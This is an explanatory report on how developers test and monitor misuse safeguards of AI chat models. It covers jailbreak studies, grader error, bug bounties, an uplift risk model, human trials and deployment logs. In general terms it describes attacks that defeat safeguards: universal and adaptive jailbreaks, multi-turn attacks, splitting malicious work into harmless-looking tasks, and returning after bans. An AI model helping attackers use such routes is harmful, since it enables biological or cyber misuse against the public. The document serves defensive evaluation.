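By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, then probably fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations work. This limit is useful but applies only to combinations of the techniques in the pool. The costs are also not market prices. Timm and colleagues regard them as a way to compare models, and a developer would need further assumptions to estimate risk from them.

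Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. A developer that ran only the random search would therefore badly underestimate a skilled attacker. But the two searches succeeded most often against the same models and on the same kinds of harm, with a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively but did not find different ones.

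Separate results for each kind of harm can reveal trade-offs that a total would hide. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many or more on the newer model. A developer could cite the improvement as evidence for meeting a biological requirement, but not a cyber one.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but other tests suggest that these are the more serious threat to well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed attacks that disguise the request almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial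 Intelligence, later extended the study to Fable 5.1.

Test results also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading models first with single messages and then with conversations of several messages. The two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different failures. A developer that tests only single messages could therefore misjudge which of its models is safest or which weakness to fix first.

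### Testing the model alone or the whole system

The chat model in the running example has refusal training and classifiers around it. Testing the model alone shows how well the refusal training works and what would happen if a business partner left out the classifiers. Testing the whole system shows what a novice on the public website would face.

Testing a model alone can give very different results from testing it with its safety filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on systems that filter both the request and the answer. Nearly every jailbreak technique triggered at least one filter. They infer that earlier studies, which tested only the model, may have overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice.

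This is good news for developers that use filters, but a developer that uses only one would catch less, because the result counts jailbreaks caught by at least one filter. The jailbreaks were also designed to get past the model's training, and an attacker who knows about the filters will prepare for those as well. In 2025, researchers found that a layered defence that had held against ordinary attacks failed against attacks designed for its layers.

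Outsiders often cannot tell which layer stopped an attack. LatchBio could not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other safeguards in its tests, because the providers' systems are closed. The developer can measure a layer's effect by repeating a test with that layer switched off. If the system blocks 99% of attacks with its classifiers on and 40% with them off, it depends heavily on the classifiers, and the developer should direct its hardest attacks at them. A developer can compare its own score with an outside figure such as Gray Swan's only if both tests included the same kinds of filter.

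### How much the result depends on the grader

Fixed prompt sets and automated attacks produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually rely on automatic graders. Some are classifiers trained for the task, and others are general chat models told to judge each answer. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared both kinds with human judgements of 596 answers. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct.

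A grader's recall is the percentage of harmful answers that it flags, and its precision is the percentage of its flags that are correct. The dedicated classifier had high recall, but the three chat models' recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column of the table shows the success rate that each grader would have reported for the same 596 answers.

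| Grader | Recall | Precision | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A developer using the last grader could report a 3% attack success rate when the true rate was 45%. When Gao surrounded harmful answers with harmless text, each chat model reversed between 57% and 100% of its previously correct verdicts, while the dedicated classifier reversed 3.4%. The three chat models are small and fairly old, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a good modern grader should do better. The study gives developers a reason to check their graders, but it doesn't estimate how often current ones fail.

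If a developer knows its grader's precision and recall, it can correct the reported rate:

> true success rate = reported success rate × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the successes that the grader missed. For Gao's dedicated classifier, 53% × 0.835 ÷ 0.974 gives the correct 45%. Gao recommends multiplying by precision, but that alone does not help with graders that miss most of the harm.

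The correction works only if precision and recall were measured on answers like those in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic graders against more than 6,000 human labels of answers that four open models gave under attack, and the graders did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful became the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms. People labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged. This left out the easy refusals, so graders would probably be more accurate over a whole test. But the study also found that graders could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. A majority vote of three graders, which the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used, is therefore no substitute for human checks.

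Timm and colleagues checked their grader, which combined three scores from a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks (33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber). For two-thirds of the sample, the testers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, so if the grader flagged fewer than half of the answers in the full test, it probably missed a larger share of the successes there.

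These misses matter because of the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If a biology jailbreak worked on every request and the grader missed 33% of the successes at random, the recorded success rate would be 67% and the jailbreak would not count as universal. The misses cannot have been that evenly spread, since the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the errors do not affect the comparison between models.

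### Human red teaming and bug bounties

A human red team gets access to the system, a list of questions the system should refuse, and a limited time to get answers. People can invent attacks that no automated tool includes.

Anthropic ran two well-known bug bounties on its constitutional classifiers, which check requests and answers against a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, but nobody found one. However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result was not evidence about a product Anthropic could sell.

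In February 2025, Anthropic put a more practical version online for about a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In early 2026, Anthropic reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on a successor that uses less compute.

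Totals like these can overstate how deeply the safeguards were tested. If 183 people share 3,000 hours, they average about 16 hours each, and most of them probably repeat the same early steps. One expert who spent 3,000 hours could build on every partial success. The developer should therefore report the total, how the hours were distributed, and how far the best participants got.

The AI Security Institute, which independently tests many companies' systems, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its 2025 report compared two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute expected a novice to need far longer. Still, it had found a universal jailbreak for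 every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Progress was uneven at that time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, the speaker said the team needed about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak the latest models from different providers. For kinds of misuse that developers had worked less hard to prevent, the team needed about 10 minutes.

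The most recent published time, from May 2026, is about six hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times story, reports that the Institute's red team took that long to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This may mean that developers now protect against cyber misuse nearly as well as they protected against biological misuse in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable because getting hacking tips may be easier than finding a jailbreak that works on most requests.

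Public competitions involve many more people. In Gray Swan's 12-day challenge in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, succeeded even once, so a developer that hired a few testers at random could easily hire none who would get past the safeguards.

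Gray Swan (2025) summarised an earlier competition with the Institute, in which 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded and participants won $171,800 in prizes. The difference between this 3.4% success rate and the later competition's rate does not show progress, because the 2025 participants attacked different models and tried to make AI agents perform harmful actions. The Institute used attacks from the 2025 competition to test whether more capable models are harder to break. Scores on a standard test of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable successor will be harder to break, and has to test it.

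### What the three designs share

All three designs start from a list of things the system should refuse to do. Timm and colleagues used the same 360 requests for the random and expert attacks, and Anthropic gave its human testers ten questions and later eight. If a list leaves out an important step in making a weapon, more attacks or more testers will not reveal it. The developer can reduce this risk by having different experts write the list for each test.

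Another common limit is that testers mostly measure whether the system complied, not whether its answer would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful even if its instructions would fail. Timm and colleagues required specific and relevant answers but did not check their accuracy. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues warn developers not to rely on this, because newer research indicates that the effect disappears as models become more capable.

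All three designs may also rely on the same automatic grader and so miss the same successful attacks. Human red teaming avoids this only if people, not the grader, read the answers and decide which bounty claims to pay.

Testers' incentives also affect what a developer learns. Employees might hesitate to delay a launch. Bounty hunters have little reason to continue once success looks unlikely, and someone with a good jailbreak could earn more by selling it or get more attention by publishing it. Even those who want to report a jailbreak may not know how. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. A lack of reports may therefore mean that the safeguards are strong, that the reward is too small or that finders feared the consequences.

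Finally, tests run for a limited time, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Gray Swan's latest competition lasted 12 days, and Anthropic's first bounty lasted two months.

### Where the results disagree

Test results differ most between human red teaming and adaptive software. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that gets past the strongest safeguards in commercial use, including classifier systems that had survived thousands of hours of human red teaming. Before this attack existed, a developer might reasonably have treated those human hours as its best evidence and left out adaptive software as a cheaper substitute.

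Tests of the same product also give different results. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages, with success rates of up to 88%. Both findings can be correct, because Timm and colleagues looked for a prepared attack that would work on most requests, whereas Cisco's researchers could adjust their approach during each conversation. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the products.

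Which of these findings matters more depends on the requirement. If the chat model must never give a novice even one dangerous answer, a single successful conversation counts against the safeguards. If the safeguards must prevent sustained help with a long project, the developer needs to know whether the attacker could repeat the success on dozens of questions without getting banned.

Tests with different designs agree on some points. Timm and colleagues found Google's model much easier to break than OpenAI's in July 2026, and Gray Swan found the same order, with a smaller difference, for newer models in November. The two groups used different requests and attacks, so their agreement is more convincing than the same result from two runs of either test. But this agreement is only about which developer's safeguards are stronger, and a model that ranks first in every test can still fail its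 developer's requirement.

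## Turning attack effort into an estimate of risk

A red team reports how long its attacks took and how often they worked, but a safeguard requirement is about harm. To compare the two, a developer has to estimate how many potential attackers the extra work would deter. Clymer and colleagues show one way to do this in their example safety case, where a hypothetical developer measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards and converts that delay into expected harm per year, such as deaths or financial losses. The developer then compares the increase in harm with its risk threshold.

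### Measuring the time needed to get past the safeguards

Experts on the threat begin by writing a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to demonstrate that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests. The staff who build the safeguards should not see the set, because they might tune the safeguards to it.

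The red team then tries to get the assistant to answer as many of the requests as possible. Testers can reword or split a request, take the requests in any order, and use anything a novice could find or afford, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors should not own shares in the developer, since shareholders would profit from a release.

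Each tester's result is an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests the tester had fulfilled after a given time spent on the safeguards. The shape of the curve matters as well as the total. Suppose two testers each need 40 days to fulfil 40 requests. One fulfils a request every day, while the other fulfils none for 39 days, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all 40 on the last day. The second result is more worrying because a novice who copies the jailbreak can skip the 39 days.

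The developer tests account bans separately, because repeatedly banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more. In the main test, instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty to their scores for each ban. To set the penalty, a different red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team could not try. If a tester spends 30 days on jailbreaks and triggers five bans that would each take a novice two days to get around, the total evasion time is 40 days.

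The schedule for retraining on new jailbreaks also needs adjusting for the test. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests between daily updates, while a real novice, who also has laboratory work to do, might use at most three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

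Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the longest test. Doing this reliably is hard, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously.

### From delay to risk

A delay reduces risk only if some attackers give up before they finish. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine two functions. The success curve, p(t), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t. The function f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to invest. If a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success, the yearly risk is

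> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average probability of success over all attackers, patient and impatient. The developer calculates the risk with different success curves: p₀ if it releases no assistant, p₁ if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and p₂ if it releases the assistant with safeguards. The uplift is the difference that the release makes:

> U = R(with safeguards) − R(no assistant)

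The formula for the risk without an assistant should use p₀. At least one copy of the paper has p₁ there, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines p₀ but never uses it otherwise. Using p₁ would subtract too much, and might lead someone to conclude that releasing the assistant makes attacks rarer.

Threat experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p₀, and use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate p₁. The red team's results come in only at p₂, which the developer gets by moving p₁ to the right:

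> p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. For example, a novice who makes two requests a day needs 20 days to make 40 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20 with an unprotected model.

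### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ten people a year set out to make a biological weapon. The time each person persists follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the probability that someone is still working after t days is e^(−t/30). Anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. The work takes 90 days without AI, 20 days with a chat model that has no safeguards and 60 days with one that does.

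The expected number of successes per year is 10 × 0.05 × e^(−t/30), where t is the number of days the work takes. This gives about 0.025 without AI, 0.257 with the unprotected model and 0.068 with safeguards. The safeguards therefore reduce the uplift from about 0.23 successes a year to 0.04. Multiplying by D would convert these figures into deaths or financial losses.

Suppose the developer has set its threshold at 0.05 additional successes a year. The chat model passes, but the result depends heavily on how persistent the attackers are:

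| Mean persistence | Successes without AI | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.001 | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 30 days | 0.025 | 0.257 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| 60 days | 0.112 | 0.358 | 0.184 | 0.072 |

Increasing the mean persistence from 30 days to 34 would be enough to make the chat model fail. An expert probably could not tell those two values apart.

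The example also assumes much stronger safeguards than published tests have found. The AI Security Institute's expert spent about seven hours on a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. If a novice needed ten times as long, the jailbreak would add about nine working days. The work would then take 29 days instead of 60, and the uplift would be 0.165. Bans and retraining would add to the delay, but they would have to add about a month to bring it to the 40 days in the example.

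### Responding when safeguards fail

An estimate made before release can go out of date, so the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases an assistant only if the risk estimated from tests is below the threshold. It keeps testing while the assistant is available, using red teams that can spend months on an attack and search the internet for new jailbreaks. If a test leads the developer to predict that the risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

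Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough for the developer to respond. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attempts are slow and most novices still have work to do when the jailbreak appears. The developer therefore has about two months to spare.

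The simulation assumes that the jailbroken assistant behaves like one without safeguards, that novices partway through an attempt keep their progress, and that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when. The last assumption seems the least realistic, because a widely reported jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

The three-month figure also depends on the settings. In the invented example, the risk would exceed the threshold almost immediately, because it was already close and people partway through their work could do the rest three times as fast. If the developer took a month to respond, the expected number of successes would rise by about 0.02, which is half of a normal year's uplift. That would be enough to put the year's total over the threshold, so the developer would need to respond within days.

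The paper's outline of the simulation code seems to double-count the progress a novice makes before the jailbreak. If the actual simulation does the same, it overstates the risk after a jailbreak, and correcting it would give the developer more than three months.

### The claims in the safety case

Clymer and colleagues arrange the argument as a tree of claims:

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
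| C0 | With its safeguards, the assistant does not raise risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | The assistant could raise risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' assessment of the capability tests |
| C2 | While the safeguards and policies are in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | The three policies |
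| C2.2 | The tests do not underestimate the risk over the next month | Red-team tests, the ban test, the uplift model and the simulation |
| C2.3 | The estimated risk over the next month is below the threshold | The result of the calculation |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and remain effective | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

C1 rules out every attacker except novices and every route except one. This makes the rest of the case manageable, but C1 would be false for a model, such as Mythos 5, that could also help well-resourced groups. Its developer would need another branch of the tree for those groups, with more capable testers and different success curves.

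Most of the technical work supports C2.2. For this claim to hold, the requests must represent what novices would ask, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the real ones, and the testers must be more competent than the average novice and have at least the same resources. The model must also behave the same way in tests as it does after release. The estimate of how much bans hinder attackers, the uplift model and the simulation must all be conservative.

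The tree often gives "expert assessment" as evidence, for example for the choice of requests and for all the inputs to the uplift model. The evidence for C2.1 is the developer's policy, which shows that the developer intends to respond within a month but not that it can. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release. A record of these drills would support C2.1 better than the policy alone.

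### What trials with people show about the success curves

A developer can replace some expert judgements with human uplift trials, which compare people with access to AI to people who have only ordinary tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had leading AI models from mid-2025 without safety classifiers. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

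These percentages are rough estimates of p₁ and p₀ after eight weeks, for part of one route to harm. They suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices little uplift, even without safeguards. By contrast, the unprotected model in the invented example makes success ten times as likely.

The trial was too small to rule out every increase that would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and test whether the results exclude it. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. It excludes a fivefold increase in the rate of completing these tasks within eight weeks, but not a doubling.

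Eight weeks may also be too short to show the part of the curve that matters for attackers who persist for several months. A larger share of the people with AI completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. With more time, this progress might have led to more completed work, or the same obstacles might have stopped both groups.

Whether newer models would help more depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better advice from a model would make little difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs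 only basic laboratory skills. If both articles are right, p₁ may be considerably higher for a current model than the 2025 trial suggests, and a developer should not reuse the trial's figure without new evidence.

Trials of computer-based tasks have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A correct answer is only one step towards finished laboratory work, so this ratio cannot substitute for the difference between p₁ and p₀. The study also provides some evidence about evasion time, because nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

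*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested a model before release by asking people with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Amazon confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second, much like a novice who is partway through an attempt when a jailbreak appears. A developer could use a similar comparison to check the simulation's assumption about such novices. However, experts estimated the plans' chances of success, so the results are still expert judgements.

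The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of task. Clymer and colleagues use as their baseline a world in which the developer releases no assistant but attackers may already have another company's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, does. If an existing model already allowed novices to finish the work in 60 days, the baseline in the invented example would be 0.068 and the uplift from the new chat model would be zero. This comparison is a fair measure of one release, but if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, the total risk can keep rising while each developer reports little uplift.

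Trials with novices also provide little evidence about other users. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A developer whose requirement covers such people needs separate success curves for them.

Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every release. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out during it. METR proposes about two such trials a year, with faster tests of each new model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. METR's proposal works only for releases that the developer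 can reverse, because a trial might show that a model needs stronger safeguards after people have started using it.

### How reliable the experts' estimates are

No trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist or how much damage they will do, so the developer has to rely on experts for those inputs. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested experts on a question where their predictions could be checked. They asked 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict Hong and colleagues' results before those results were known.

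| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, forecasters | 8% | 16% |

The median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, had the largest errors, although the groups were too small to rank with confidence.

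Errors like these do not always make an estimate more cautious. Overestimating p₁ makes the assistant look more dangerous, but overestimating p₀ makes it look safer, because the developer subtracts the risk without AI. A cautious developer should therefore use a high estimate of p₁ and a low estimate of p₀.

Estimates of the overall risk vary even more. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts also gave a median of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting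 test. The two medians are the same, but a developer that used only a median would hide most of the variation in the answers. It should also calculate the uplift with the lowest and highest plausible inputs, and report whether the assistant passes in every case.

### Six simplifying assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Each could fail in a way that understates the risk:

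| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every success takes at least two weeks of work | A faster route to harm would not count as an attempt |
| A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly | A news story could prompt many attempts at once |
| Attempts are independent | A successful attacker could publish instructions for others |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It could also encourage more people to try or help them do more damage |
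| Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They could ask only for what the safeguards allow and look up the rest |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | They could work faster by asking more |

The risk estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant only saves time. If releasing the chat model in the invented example doubled the number of attempts from ten to 20 a year, the uplift would rise from 0.043 to 0.110. It would also rise to 0.110 if attempts stayed at ten a year but attacks with the chat model did twice as much damage.

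The assumption about requests can be wrong in both directions. If evading the safeguards took 100 days, the formula would give a lower risk with the chat model than without it, although a real novice would stop using the model. The developer should count this as zero uplift. But a novice might get harmless laboratory advice from the chat model and find the blocked information elsewhere. If that took 50 days in total, the uplift would be 0.07 and the chat model would fail. A red team that tries only to get harmful requests answered would not discover this route.

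### Harms that need only a few requests

The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. Suppose the novice in the invented example needed only two answers from the chat model instead of 40, and still spent a day getting past the safeguards for each one. The safeguards would lengthen the work from 20 days to 22, removing only about 7% of the uplift. Bans and retraining would help little, because the novice would have both answers before the developer could react.

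Clymer and colleagues recognise this limit and leave open the question of how to handle threats that develop too quickly for a developer to respond. They also find it difficult to cover harms that can be caused in many ways, such as through the many kinds of malicious software. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers cannot get the assistant to help with that task, they probably cannot get help with harder ones. The developer would still need evidence that the task it chose is among the easiest.

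They call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally better than no model. Cautious inputs can make up for some of the uncertainty, but estimates that are too cautious may repeatedly raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit. The AI Security Institute, which helped write the example, expects developers to adapt it to other threats, stricter thresholds and additional safeguards.

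## Evidence from deployed systems and the plan for reassessment

Once a model is deployed, its developer can compare its estimates with how people use the model. It has records of blocked requests and banned accounts, reports from outsiders and, if it keeps them, users' conversations. These records can reveal things that no test would, but they are incomplete. A developer that doesn't know what they leave out may mistake a lack of alarms for proof that nobody is misusing the model.

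### What real use shows

Real attackers pursue their own goals instead of working through a tester's list, and they adapt to what the safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to develop malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. Testing with a fixed set of openly malicious prompts would have missed this weakness.

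Real use also involves far more exchanges than any test. If a safeguard fails once in a million exchanges, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering a failure. A service that handles 100 million exchanges would produce about 100 failures, although the developer would still have to find them.

Attackers also use routes that a test plan may leave out. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A red team that tests only the public website would not find out how quickly the developer would notice a stolen key.

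Records of real use can replace some of the guesses in a risk estimate. For example, Anthropic can compare a red team's estimate of how long a banned user needs to regain access with real cases. One operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude returned within days of being banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Neither was a lone novice, so these cases are better evidence about organisations than about the novice in the running example.

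### What monitoring misses

Monitoring can reveal only what the developer logs, and staff mostly look at what an automatic system has flagged. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. The platform that returned after its ban had used a service with this kind of agreement to hide what its users were asking.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It is doing this because a biological weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless, so staff can recognise it only by looking at many of them together. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers in this way. But customers that negotiated for no data retention lose some privacy, and 30 days may be too short. If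 a novice's work takes 60 days, as in the invented example, the records would never hold more than half of it at once.

Sampling is another way monitoring can miss misuse. Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models, mainly to catch models that misbehave, and according to ai.rud.is, the monitor checks only 0.2% of one category of this traffic. If a developer monitored customers at that rate, someone who sent 40 dangerous requests would have about an 8% chance of having even one checked. The chance would reach 50% after about 350 requests.

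Trends in the records are also hard to interpret. Coin Insider describes an Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of threat actors rated medium risk or higher nearly doubled, but this may be because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at recognising dangerous ones. The study also cannot cover attackers Anthropic never noticed.

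Getting no flags at all is the most ambiguous result, because it could mean that nobody tried to misuse the model, that the classifiers missed the attempts, or that the classifiers were not running.

### Eleven months without classifiers

For eleven months, Anthropic did not run its classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback on them. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic released its first models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

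The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. The Next Web does not explain what led Anthropic to discover this. If it was a routine check, the next such gap would probably be found too, but if it was a lucky accident, the next one might be missed. An alarm for a sudden fall in flags would not have helped, because the classifiers had never run on these platforms and so the number of flags never fell.

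The contractors were not a trusted group. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

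To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written in that period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | 0 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
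| Other conversations | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or harmless research. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) disagrees, arguing that an attacker stuck on one problem could benefit greatly from a single conversation.

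The search results suggest that widespread, open misuse is unlikely, but they cannot rule out a few serious cases. Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous transcripts, just as an automatic grader can miss successful attacks. Anthropic could estimate how many by checking what share of the red-teamers' dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 flagged. The search would also have had difficulty detecting someone who spread innocent-looking questions across many separate conversations.

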